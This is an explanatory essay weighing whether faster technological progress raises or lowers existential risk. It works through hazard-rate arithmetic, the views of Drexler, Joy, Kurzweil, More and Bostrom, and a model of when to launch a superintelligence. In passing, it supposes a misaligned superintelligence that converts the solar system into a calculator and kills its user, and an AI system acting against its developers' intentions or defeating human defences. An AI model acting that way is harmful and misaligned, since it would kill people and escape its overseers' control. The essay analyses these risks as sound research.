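# Does faster technological progress raise or lower existential risk?

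## What does it mean to say that speed changes existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether faster technological progress raises or lowers it. Many transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence, think advanced technology protects humanity, so getting it sooner shortens the time in danger. Their critics answer that weapons, accidents and machines beyond human control can arrive before the defences, safety research and laws that would contain them.

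The two camps overlap. Max More's 1990 definition of transhumanism, which he quotes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, includes the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. But in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom left acceleration out of the definition and made the study of technology's dangers part of the movement's work. So a transhumanist can consistently want some technologies to come later.

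### The basic terms

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and called only the global and terminal ones "existential". This excludes a conventional world war, from which humanity could eventually recover, but includes what he calls a "crunch", where human life goes on but people never develop into a technologically enhanced posthumanity. A permanent halt to technology is therefore itself an existential catastrophe, so the definition already decides much of the argument about speed. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count only extinction and equally complete, permanent losses of human welfare. Their narrower definition leaves open whether technological stagnation is safe.

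Superintelligence means an artificial system far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, which Bostrom takes to include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He remarks that such a system may be the last invention humans ever need to make, since it could take over research and development. It matters so much to both sides of the debate because it could speed up every other technology, protective or destructive.

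A superintelligence could also go badly wrong by itself. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks one to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This would be a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

Acceleration means moving faster along a path of technological development. Unless someone names a particular field, it applies to every field, so the same inventions, including both engineered viruses and vaccines, arrive in the same order but sooner.

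### Adding up a hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI, considers a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12, but the probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%. Simple addition overstates the probability because each month's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the earlier months.

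An exact formula connects the two numbers. Cut the time into very short steps of length dt. If the hazard rate at some moment is h, the chance of getting through the next step is 1 − h·dt, and the chance of getting through all the steps is the product of these terms. As the steps shrink, the product approaches

S = exp(−X)

where S is the probability of survival and X is the cumulative risk, that is, the area under the hazard curve (the graph of the hazard rate against time). The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−X). For small values it is nearly equal to X. For large ones it falls well short: a 75% chance of catastrophe, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses in a worked example about losing control of AI, corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.386 in Gan's calculation.

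Over very long periods, even a low constant hazard makes catastrophe almost certain. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. If the rate never falls, the cumulative hazard X grows without limit and the probability of survival S goes to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough that X stays finite.

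Anyone who thinks the present is dangerous and still hopes for a long future is therefore relying on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its supporters mostly assert it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has lacked a strong defence. The case for hurrying depends heavily on this hypothesis, because otherwise there would be no safer period to reach sooner.

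### Risk by the year and risk by the invention

A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology. Asteroids are the usual example. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that an undefended Earth is more likely to suffer an impact by 2030 than by 2029, because the period is longer. Nuclear arsenals pose a similar risk, since someone might fire the missiles in any year they are on alert.

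Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and needs 100 years to develop whatever will end that risk. The cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If humanity needs only 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.05 and the chance is about 4.9%. The chance falls by almost half because humanity is exposed for half as long, although the risk in each year is the same.

Transition risk, which some authors call step risk, comes from adopting a new technology. Suppose an invention carries a one-off 10% chance of catastrophe when people first switch it on. The chance is the same whether they do so in 2050 or 2100, and they can avoid it only by never switching the invention on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a series of such experiments to the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology. In Russian roulette, pulling the trigger earlier does not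 change the number of bullets.

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe if development takes 100 years | Chance if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| One-off transition risk of 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 18.6% | 14.4% |

On these numbers, a world that faces both dangers should still move fast. That conclusion depends heavily on the table's assumption that the transition risk is 10% at any pace. If faster progress leaves less time for testing and raises the transition risk to 15%, the fast world's total risk becomes 19.1%, slightly higher than the slow world's. The two totals are equal when the fast world's transition risk is a little above 14%. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether faster progress would push the transition risk past a point like that.

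A single technology can carry both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, having a powerful AI system in use is a state risk, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk without changing the step risk. Delay therefore helps only if something useful happens in the extra time. Gan suggests safety research, which builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system, but says nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides.

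The natural state risks that speed could cut short are tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) for an estimate that natural catastrophes threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. That is less than about one in 8,700 per century, and halving it would justify very little haste. Any strong argument for speed therefore has to come from man-made state risks, such as nuclear arsenals and a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, which remain dangerous for as long as the capability lasts. Because such risks exist, the EA Forum entry is too quick to infer that most existential risk lies in transitions on the ground that state risks tend to be natural and step risks man-made.

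According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, he came to judge the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI, and so thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. In the notes, Kenzi Amodei replies that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations suggests that something very hard, a "Great Filter", stands between an ordinary star and a civilisation that spreads through space. A runaway superintelligence would also spread visibly, so if the filter lies in humanity's future, it is probably something else, and it may well come before AI. Waiting would then be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. But this argument only works if the filter lies ahead of humanity, and the hard part may instead have been the origin of life, which is in the past.

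### The gap between attack and defence

A state risk can begin when a danger becomes possible, such as when someone learns how to build a weapon, and end when an adequate defence is in place. The time between the two is called the vulnerability window. Bostrom described such a period in 2002 for self-replicating robots the size of bacteria. He thought a destructive robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide system for stopping it, so the weapon would probably come first. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers succeed relative to the effort defenders must make.

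In a simple example without acceleration, the attack becomes possible in year 20 and the defence arrives in year 30. The hazard rate is 1% a year between those dates and zero otherwise.

| Pace of progress | Attack possible | Defence in place | Window | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 4.9% |
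| Defence speeds up more | Year 18 | Year 22 | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Attack speeds up more | Year 8 | Year 25 | 17 years | 15.6% |

If attack speeds up more than defence, humanity gets its defence five years earlier than it would have without acceleration but spends seven more years exposed. If defence speeds up enough to arrive before the attack, there is no period of exposure.

Doubling the speed of everything would halve the window, but some activities are hard to speed up. After a defence is invented, factories must produce it, and governments must agree to pay for it and sometimes to require it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the last century's discoveries, from quantum theory to jet aircraft, compressed into a decade. If a law still took five years to pass, fifty years' worth of discoveries would be made in the meantime.

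Faster research can lengthen the window if the defence also depends on steps that don't speed up. Suppose the timeline's 30 years to a working defence consist of research followed by manufacturing and lawmaking, and only the research goes twice as fast. The attack now becomes possible in year 10. If manufacturing and lawmaking take 5 years, the window shrinks from 10 years to 7.5. If they take 10, it stays at 10. If they take 15, the research finishes in year 7.5 and the defence is ready in year 22.5, so the window grows to 12.5 years, even though every laboratory, including the defensive ones, doubled its speed.

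### Three proposals about speed

People who say that faster is safer may be recommending quite different things.

Some people want to speed up everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of acceleration and find that it usually lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged when the risk depends on the level of technology. Their basic result holds only if the acceleration is perfectly balanced, meaning that it moves every determinant of the hazard rate forward together. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growing faster than that rate would increase risk, even if everything sped up together.

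Others would speed up only protective technologies. This is one form of what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones to change the order in which they arrive. A government that funds vaccines while restricting research into deadlier viruses is trying to do this. It can consistently oppose speeding up every technology alike, and it need not believe that progress as a whole is safe, but someone has to distinguish the protective research from the dangerous research.

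A third group wants to speed up AI. One version of the reasoning, in Bostrom's FAQ, is that it would be better for superintelligence to come before dangerous self-replicating machines, because it could shorten the period between their arrival and an effective defence against them. This argument is about the order in which technologies arrive, so it could justify hurrying AI while holding other technologies back. It also means that humanity would face the risk of the transition to superintelligence first.

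The first of these proposals is easily confused with the last. The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls it "the solution to AI risk", cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper in support, but a theorem about speeding up all technologies together cannot show that speeding up one of them is safe. Even "speeding up AI" is ambiguous, because a company can use the same computer chips to make its systems more capable or to make them safer. Gan treats these as rival uses, so a policy that favours one slows the other. Someone who wants more capable AI sooner has to argue that it will help defenders more than attackers, and that it will remove more danger than building it creates.

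## Why did transhumanists come to see faster technology as protection?

The belief that new technology can protect people from other new technology developed during a debate about molecular machines. In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Drexler (1986) described hypothetical devices called assemblers that would build objects molecule by molecule. An assembler that could copy itself, known as a replicator, might crowd out natural bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. Drexler still wanted the democracies to build assemblers first, because he thought nobody could build a defence without them.

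### A defence that arrives second

He reached this view by ruling out ways of stopping the research. If some researchers abstain, others carry on. If one country bans the work, a more repressive one may take the lead. A worldwide treaty would have to draw a line between permitted and forbidden research, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also struggle to find a microscopic replicator or a piece of software, which are easier to hide than a reactor. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear powers and then trusting the conqueror to give up the technology too.

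Drexler also expected attackers to have the advantage at first. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system for stopping it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Even if the most careful group leads the field, there will be "a time of danger" when the weapon is possible but the defence is not ready.

His proposed defence was an "active shield", a population of nanomachines that would hunt down hostile replicators as white blood cells hunt down germs. He thought it could work for two reasons. First, living things have held off replicators for a billion years, helped by the advantages of defending their own territory, such as stockpiled resources and local knowledge. Second, the leading group would have automated engineering. If its machines designed things a million times faster than human engineers, they would make a million years' worth of progress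 on the shield in one year.

Much of Drexler's practical advice is about how to gain that time. The leaders could release only limited assemblers, which make a fixed set of products and cannot copy themselves indefinitely. Researchers could experiment inside sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would incinerate their contents if anyone tried to open them. The leaders could also destroy the records of how they made the first assemblers. He wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of threats until the shield was ready.

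The founding text of this tradition doesn't recommend faster progress in general. The shield depends on a lead, and a rival with the same machines would get the same millionfold speed-up. Drexler warned that being a single day behind could be fatal. Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation*, interprets him as saying that a quicker pace makes a fatal error more likely, so people need better foresight.

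The comparison with immune systems also offers limited reassurance, because a planetary shield would have to be more reliable than an immune system. When Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, asked on a transhumanist mailing list whether active shields were feasible, fellow transhumanist Anders Sandberg answered that they were, but were unlikely to be perfect. Immune systems often fail too, but a species survives because those failures kill only some of its members, whereas a planetary shield has only one biosphere to protect.

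### Should people give up the research instead?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Drexler's book reassuring when he first read it in the 1980s, but thought some of its safeguards were naive when he reread it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves and because a small group with the right knowledge could misuse them without rare materials or large factories.

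Joy then considered shields and rejected them. He thought a nanotechnological immune system might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. Defences against the other technologies would come too late, or developing them would have side effects as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

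Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had reasoned that such weapons take great effort to invent but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme. Biological weapons also had few customers outside the military, while Joy admitted that the three technologies he feared had obvious commercial uses. Policing them would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk.

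The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of the proposed ban. He argued that nanotechnology couldn't be cancelled like a single project because miniaturisation was leading many industries to it at once, and that giving up whole fields would mean giving up treatments for cancer. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. In a 2003 comment reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he added that pursuing relinquishment would distract people from building defences.

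Whether a ban would backfire in this way depends on how much it slows each side. In the earlier example, a ten-year window with a hazard of 1% a year gave a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a ban delays the attackers from year 20 to year 40, because they must work in secret with little money, and delays the defence from year 30 to year 45. The window shrinks to five years and the chance falls to 4.9%. But if the ban delays the attackers by only five years and the defenders by twenty, the window grows to 25 years and the chance rises to 22%. Kurzweil's argument requires something like the second outcome. He wrote that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", which is plausible, but he gave no reason to think it would keep its pace without suppliers, journals or a pool of trained staff.

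He did favour what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators have to get their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying their own.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the shield. In a later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil wrote that a nanotechnological immune system would eventually have to replicate itself to keep up with more sophisticated attackers. The guideline forbids a shield that replicates in the open. Running the shield from a central server might avoid this problem, but anyone who captured the server would then control the shield. Kurzweil's own account of what the defence would need therefore seems to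 strengthen Joy's autoimmune worry.

### What the computer virus analogy needs

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up was the computer virus. Self-replicating programs of this kind hadn't existed a few decades earlier, and many people had feared they would destroy computer networks. Programmers responded with anti-virus software, and by 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at far less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computing. He gave no source for the figure, but his general point was reasonable, since the networks had survived.

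Computer networks survived viruses partly because of how anti-virus software works. Classically, an analyst obtains a copy of a virus from an infected machine and finds a pattern that identifies it, and the company sends that pattern to its other customers. The owners of the infected machines wipe them and restore their files. This method requires some machines to be infected first and the rest of the network to last until the update arrives. It also helps that the damage is usually reversible. A replicator that consumed the biosphere in days would leave no time to develop a defense and no way to undo the damage. Joy had already noted that runaway copying on a computer network at worst disables machines or the network itself. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that trial and error cannot work for existential risks in general and that, with self-replicating nanobots, "even a single breach could be terminal".

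Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that it supported his case. Because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, he said, people are more willing to release them and less worried about stopping them. He argued that the response to something deadly would be "vastly more intense".

This argument has some merit, because having fewer attackers would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attacks. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A computer virus that gets through costs some companies a week's losses, while an unstoppable replicator would end humanity. If the horror of the weapon cuts the number of attempts to ten, the chance drops to about 1%.

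The two halves of the analogy conflict. Anti-virus companies got good at their work by studying many real viruses, including ones that had got past them. Defenders who face only ten attacks in all of history, and must stop every one, have almost nothing to practise on. So there is no reason to assume they would succeed 99.9% of the time, however hard they try, even if software defenders were still ahead of attackers today.

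Drexler's sealed laboratories are a better answer to the problem than Kurzweil's analogy. Engineers could invent threats and shields there, test them against each other, and learn from failures without anyone dying. But they could test only the attacks they thought of, and they would need time to do so before a real attacker appeared. Drexler's proposal therefore supports delaying attackers as much as it supports speeding up engineers.

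Technical defenses offer the least hope against superintelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical strategy would work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around any defense a lesser one had built.

### The cost of caution

Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute and a leading transhumanist philosopher, had also answered Joy, calling relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (More, 2000). His larger contribution was a rule for making decisions about technology, which came out of a 2004 online summit where Kurzweil was a keynote participant. It opposed the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires officials to restrict an activity that might do serious harm until someone shows it to be safe.

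More's *The Proactionary Principle* started from the claim that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* quotes the first version, which says that anyone proposing a restriction should judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, and count what the restriction would sacrifice, including the opportunities it closes off. In a lecture, More (2006) complained that precaution is biased against human creations and lacks proportion. Econlib (2007) traced these arguments to the economist's idea of opportunity cost, by which preventing progress is as real a loss as an accident, even though people never see the progress they missed.

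More is right to criticise counting the harms of a new technology but not the harms of going without it. A regulator who blocks a vaccine because of its side effects has to count the people who die of the disease. The point also matters for existential risk whenever the technology given up is a defence. But More's argument doesn't account for a loss so large that nobody is left to correct the mistake.

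In a fuller statement of *The Proactionary Principle*, More ranked immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible harms above passing ones. These rules conflict for an existential danger from a future technology, which is distant, uncertain and irreversible. More offered the last two rules as a way to find the measure with the highest expected value, but following them can lead to a different choice. Ranking by certainty alone would put a disaster that will certainly kill one million people ahead of a 0.1% chance of one that kills all eight billion, yet the second has a higher expected toll of eight million deaths, even without counting future generations.

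*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the underlying dispute as one between people who would act and fix problems along the way and people who would resolve the problems beforehand. Technology usually gets safer through fixes made along the way, and More could cite centuries of success with this approach. For the dangers Joy and Drexler had in mind, however, it has the same problem as the computer virus analogy.

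The *Transhumanist Declaration* of 1998, the movement's common statement of belief, gave more weight to these dangers. In it, an international group that included More and Bostrom wrote that people have a better chance of turning technology to their advantage by embracing it than by banning it. They added that it would be tragic if needless prohibitions kept the benefits from arriving, or if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. In 2009 the organisation Humanity+ adopted a revised version that names reducing existential risks as an urgent priority and calls for heavy funding. The revised version also calls for careful deliberation about how to reduce risks while hastening beneficial applications, which is closer to choosing which technologies come first than to speeding everything up.

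### Disagreement among transhumanists

Some of the gravest warnings about technology came from transhumanists themselves. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, opened his 2002 paper by warning that humanity might be nearing a critical phase because of accelerating technological progress. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Nearly all the serious dangers on his list came from human activity, and he saw no reason to expect more of the same technology to offset them. He wrote that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them first.

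Bostrom also did not share More's faith in the freedom to innovate. If someone invented assemblers before a shield existed, he wanted strict international limits on their use, with force as a last resort against countries that refused to join. Unlike Joy, he doubted that a permanent ban could ever be completely effective, so he preferred differential technological development and included superintelligence among the technologies to hasten.

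Verdoux (2009) argued in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that technology had increased existential risk. Before 1945 there were one or two kinds of existential risk, chiefly asteroids and comets. Bostrom had listed 23, most of them products of technology, a 12- to 23-fold increase within a century. Verdoux wondered whether this might end in an "existential risk singularity", when new dangers appear so fast that survival becomes almost impossible.

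The count proves little. Four of the 23 categories are labelled "something unforeseen", and splitting the rest into 50 wouldn't make the world any more dangerous. Verdoux also cites estimates of the probability of disaster, but they don't form a trend. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction at 30% over 500 years, which is about 7% a century if the hazard is constant, while the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate was 50% for the present century. They were writing within a decade of each other, so the gap between their estimates reflects their disagreement and isn't evidence that the danger grew.

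Verdoux has a better argument about how people count defences. Suppose engineers invent replicators and then a shield that stops them. Transhumanists would celebrate the shield as progress, but humanity would only be about as safe as it was before replicators, with an expensive shield to maintain. To show that technology as a whole protects people, one would have to subtract the dangers it created from the dangers it removed. Some defences would still make people safer overall. A system for making vaccines quickly, for example, also works against natural epidemics. Verdoux, writing as Torres (2009), conceded in a summary of the paper, *Rational Capitulationism*, that defences might grow as fast as the risks, and admitted to having deliberately concentrated on the risks.

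Verdoux still endorsed transhumanism, arguing that pursuing it would raise the chance of self-destruction but that the alternatives would raise it more. Bans would create a community of amateur "nanohackers", and a return to hunting and gathering would starve most of the world's population. People with enhanced minds might also manage the dangers better than anyone alive now. Like Drexler's and Joy's, this is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on which options it considers. Verdoux considered broad bans, a ban on modifying humans, and the end of industrial society, but not a temporary delay of a few dangerous technologies, which Drexler had recommended in 1986.

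The sociologist Steve Fuller recommends More's principle in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2015, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat when it could be an opportunity. He preferred the example of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credits that kind of thinking with peacetime benefits, including the internet.

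Fuller replies that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He may be right, but this doesn't address existential risk, because Bostrom's definition excludes any disaster from which humanity can recover. Fuller's Cold War example doesn't help much either. The benefits he lists came from preparing for a war that never happened, so they show that preparation can be useful, but not whether anyone could adapt to the catastrophe itself.

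### The later accelerationists

By the 2020s the loudest calls for faster technology were coming from Silicon Valley. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. Like More, he attacked the precautionary principle. He left out the active shields, guidelines for researchers and regulatory oversight that Kurzweil had wanted alongside progress. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers part of a campaign against technology.

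Most of his claims are about prosperity. He argues that markets and technology produce growth, that cheap energy and intelligence would make almost everything abundant, and that a growing population is good. He also claims that AI will save lives, so slowing it down is "a form of murder". The deaths he means, from causes like disease and car crashes, matter a great deal but don't threaten humanity's survival. Someone could accept all these claims and still think faster AI raises the chance of extinction.

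Two of Andreessen's claims bear on existential risk. One is that liberal democracies must stay technologically strong so that their enemies don't overpower them, which resembles Drexler's case for keeping the lead. The other is that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates, as vaccines did for pandemics. But people developed those vaccines after the diseases had killed millions, and survivors were there to use them. Like Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, this shows that defenders can catch up with a threat that leaves them time.

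Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters make one argument about catastrophe, that restricting AI would concentrate it in a few governments and companies and so make tyranny more likely. Such tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and complete enough. But their main goal is the growth of civilisation and intelligence, measured by how much energy civilisation can capture and use, and their founding notes disclaim any special loyalty to biological life. A future in which machines spread across the galaxy could meet that goal even if every human had died.

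## Would superintelligence remove the other dangers if it came first?

Bostrom's case for hastening superintelligence doesn't depend on technology being safe on the whole, or even on superintelligence being safe. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that humanity would do better to meet its dangerous inventions in a particular order, with superintelligence ahead of advanced nanotechnology. The argument runs as follows:

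1. If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point.
2. A safe superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.
4. So if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and is safe, it can handle the rest.
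5. People therefore minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The third premise is only implicit in the 2003 paper, but Bostrom had stated it the year before.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% chance, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk completely. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first, its chance is 70%. The order matters even when superintelligence is by far the greater danger. With risks of 10% for nanotechnology and 50% for superintelligence, humanity's chance is 45% if nanotechnology comes first and 50% if superintelligence does. The order also matters when the protection is partial. In the first example, a superintelligence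 that removed half of the nanotechnology risk would leave humanity with a 63% chance.

These calculations assume that humanity can't avoid superintelligence. If people could permanently do without it, they would face only the 20% risk from nanotechnology, and their 80% chance of survival would be higher than with either order. The advantage of developing superintelligence first would also disappear if rushing to do so raised its risk from 30% to 44%. If the nanotechnology risk were 1% instead of 20%, a rise of only 0.7 percentage points in the risk from superintelligence would cancel the advantage.

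The words "as soon as possible" also go further than the premises, which only favour building superintelligence before the other dangerous technologies. Bostrom made this correction himself in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that if the risks from nature and from existing technology are small, the order matters and the date may not be so important. Nobody has yet built anything like Drexler's assembler. If assemblers are forty years away, a superintelligence built in thirty-nine years would satisfy the argument as well as one built next year.

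The argument applies less well to engineered pathogens, because biologists can already modify viruses. Superintelligence can't come before a danger that already partly exists, so it could only shorten the time we are exposed to that state risk.

### Yudkowsky's version

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) reached a similar conclusion by asking how each technology would affect the other. He argued that the order of development shouldn't depend on which technology is more dangerous in itself. He thought success with "Friendly AI", his term for a superintelligence with benevolent goals, would help considerably with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI friendly.

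He thought it would probably do harm. Nanotechnology could produce enormously powerful computers, which would let a team build an AI with less understanding but wouldn't help make the AI's goals safe. In the first example above, if the extra computing power raised the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 40%, the chance of surviving both technologies in the wrong order would drop from 56% to 48%.

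Bostrom had allowed one exception in 2002. Nanotechnology would make uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, much easier, and some people might think an uploaded human a safer route to superintelligence than a machine designed from scratch. Yudkowsky doubted that this route would come first and compared it to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird. He argued that anyone able to scan a brain and then improve it would already have more than enough computing power, and probably enough knowledge of how minds work, to build an AI.

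Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for trying to speed up the good technology instead of slowing the bad one. One well-funded team can speed up a technology, but slowing one takes the cooperation of most of the people working on it, and abandoning one takes the cooperation of all of them. Speeding up a technology is therefore easier, though it can still be harmful. He wanted to speed up the work of making AI friendly and counted faster computer hardware as a net loss, so his argument doesn't support speeding up AI in general.

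### What a later arrival would buy

By 2014 Bostrom had put much more weight on preparation. He gave several reasons to expect that creating superintelligence would become less risky over a few decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of how to control a superintelligence, and had found most of their best ideas about it in roughly the previous decade. If the problem proved very hard, they might still be making good progress a century later. Countries might also learn to cooperate, which would help them avoid a race, though he admitted that this second reason depends on how optimistic one is. Trends such as better surveillance and lie detection would help governments enforce agreements, but could also keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently.

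To estimate the risk of waiting, Bostrom imagined freezing technology at its present level for ten years. He thought an existential catastrophe was very unlikely during that decade, and that ten more years of preparation might significantly reduce the risk of a later transition. A ten-year delay adds little danger while state risk is low, but it would be more dangerous if it began after many people could make a deadly pathogen.

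He then asked what would happen if technology and politics moved faster while ordinary human life kept its present pace. (Speeding up everything would change no outcomes, he noted, because it would only rescale time.) People would have fewer years to prepare for each new technology. If the acceleration came from enhancing human intelligence, they might use those years better, and the people facing the final step would be smarter.

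Whether that is a good exchange depends on what they have to learn. Clever people may solve a mathematical problem sooner, but some lessons need experience. Bostrom's example is a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity would want a long time to learn how to keep the peace before that weapon was invented. The chance of catastrophe would be about 65% if ten wars followed, and 19% if two did.

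The same chapter contains an argument for starting AI research early. As the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructs it in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins earlier starts from more primitive technology and takes longer to finish, so society has more time for serious preparation. This favours starting early and finishing slowly, and it gives no reason to speed up a research effort that is already large. It also leaves out the possibility that a visible effort attracts money and competitors, which would shorten the preparation time.

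### When to launch

In 2021 Binder proposed a small mathematical model of how long it is worth waiting. Humanity faces a constant background hazard m from everything except superintelligence, and can launch a superintelligence at any time T. With probability p(T) the launch fails and humanity dies out. Otherwise the system is aligned and ends all other existential risk. Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the launch is safe, which has probability

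W(T) = exp(−mT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor shrinks over time because something else may kill everyone in the meantime, while the second, the chance of a safe launch, grows as safety research lowers p. During a short delay, the first factor falls at the proportional rate m and the second rises at the proportional rate −p′(T) / (1 − p(T)), where p′ is the rate of change of p. Waiting raises the overall chance of survival as long as the second rate is greater than m, and the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

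Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 20% today and falls by about a tenth each year, so that p(T) = 0.2 exp(−0.1T). Then −p′ is 0.1p, and the condition for the best moment becomes

0.1p / (1 − p) = m, or p = m / (m + 0.1)

With a background hazard of 1% a year, humanity should launch when the risk of failure has fallen to 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9.1%. That takes 10 × ln(0.2 / 0.091), or about 8 years.

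| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk of failure at launch | Chance of success | Chance of success if launched today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% | 80% |
| 2% | 2 years | 16.7% | 80.3% | 80% |

If the hazard is 2.5% or more, humanity's best choice is to launch at once. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence, and misjudging that danger in either direction lowers the chance of success. If the hazard is really 0.1% but people believe it is 2% and launch after two years, their chance is about 83% instead of 96%. If they make the opposite mistake and wait thirty years when the hazard is 2%, their chance is 54% instead of 80%.

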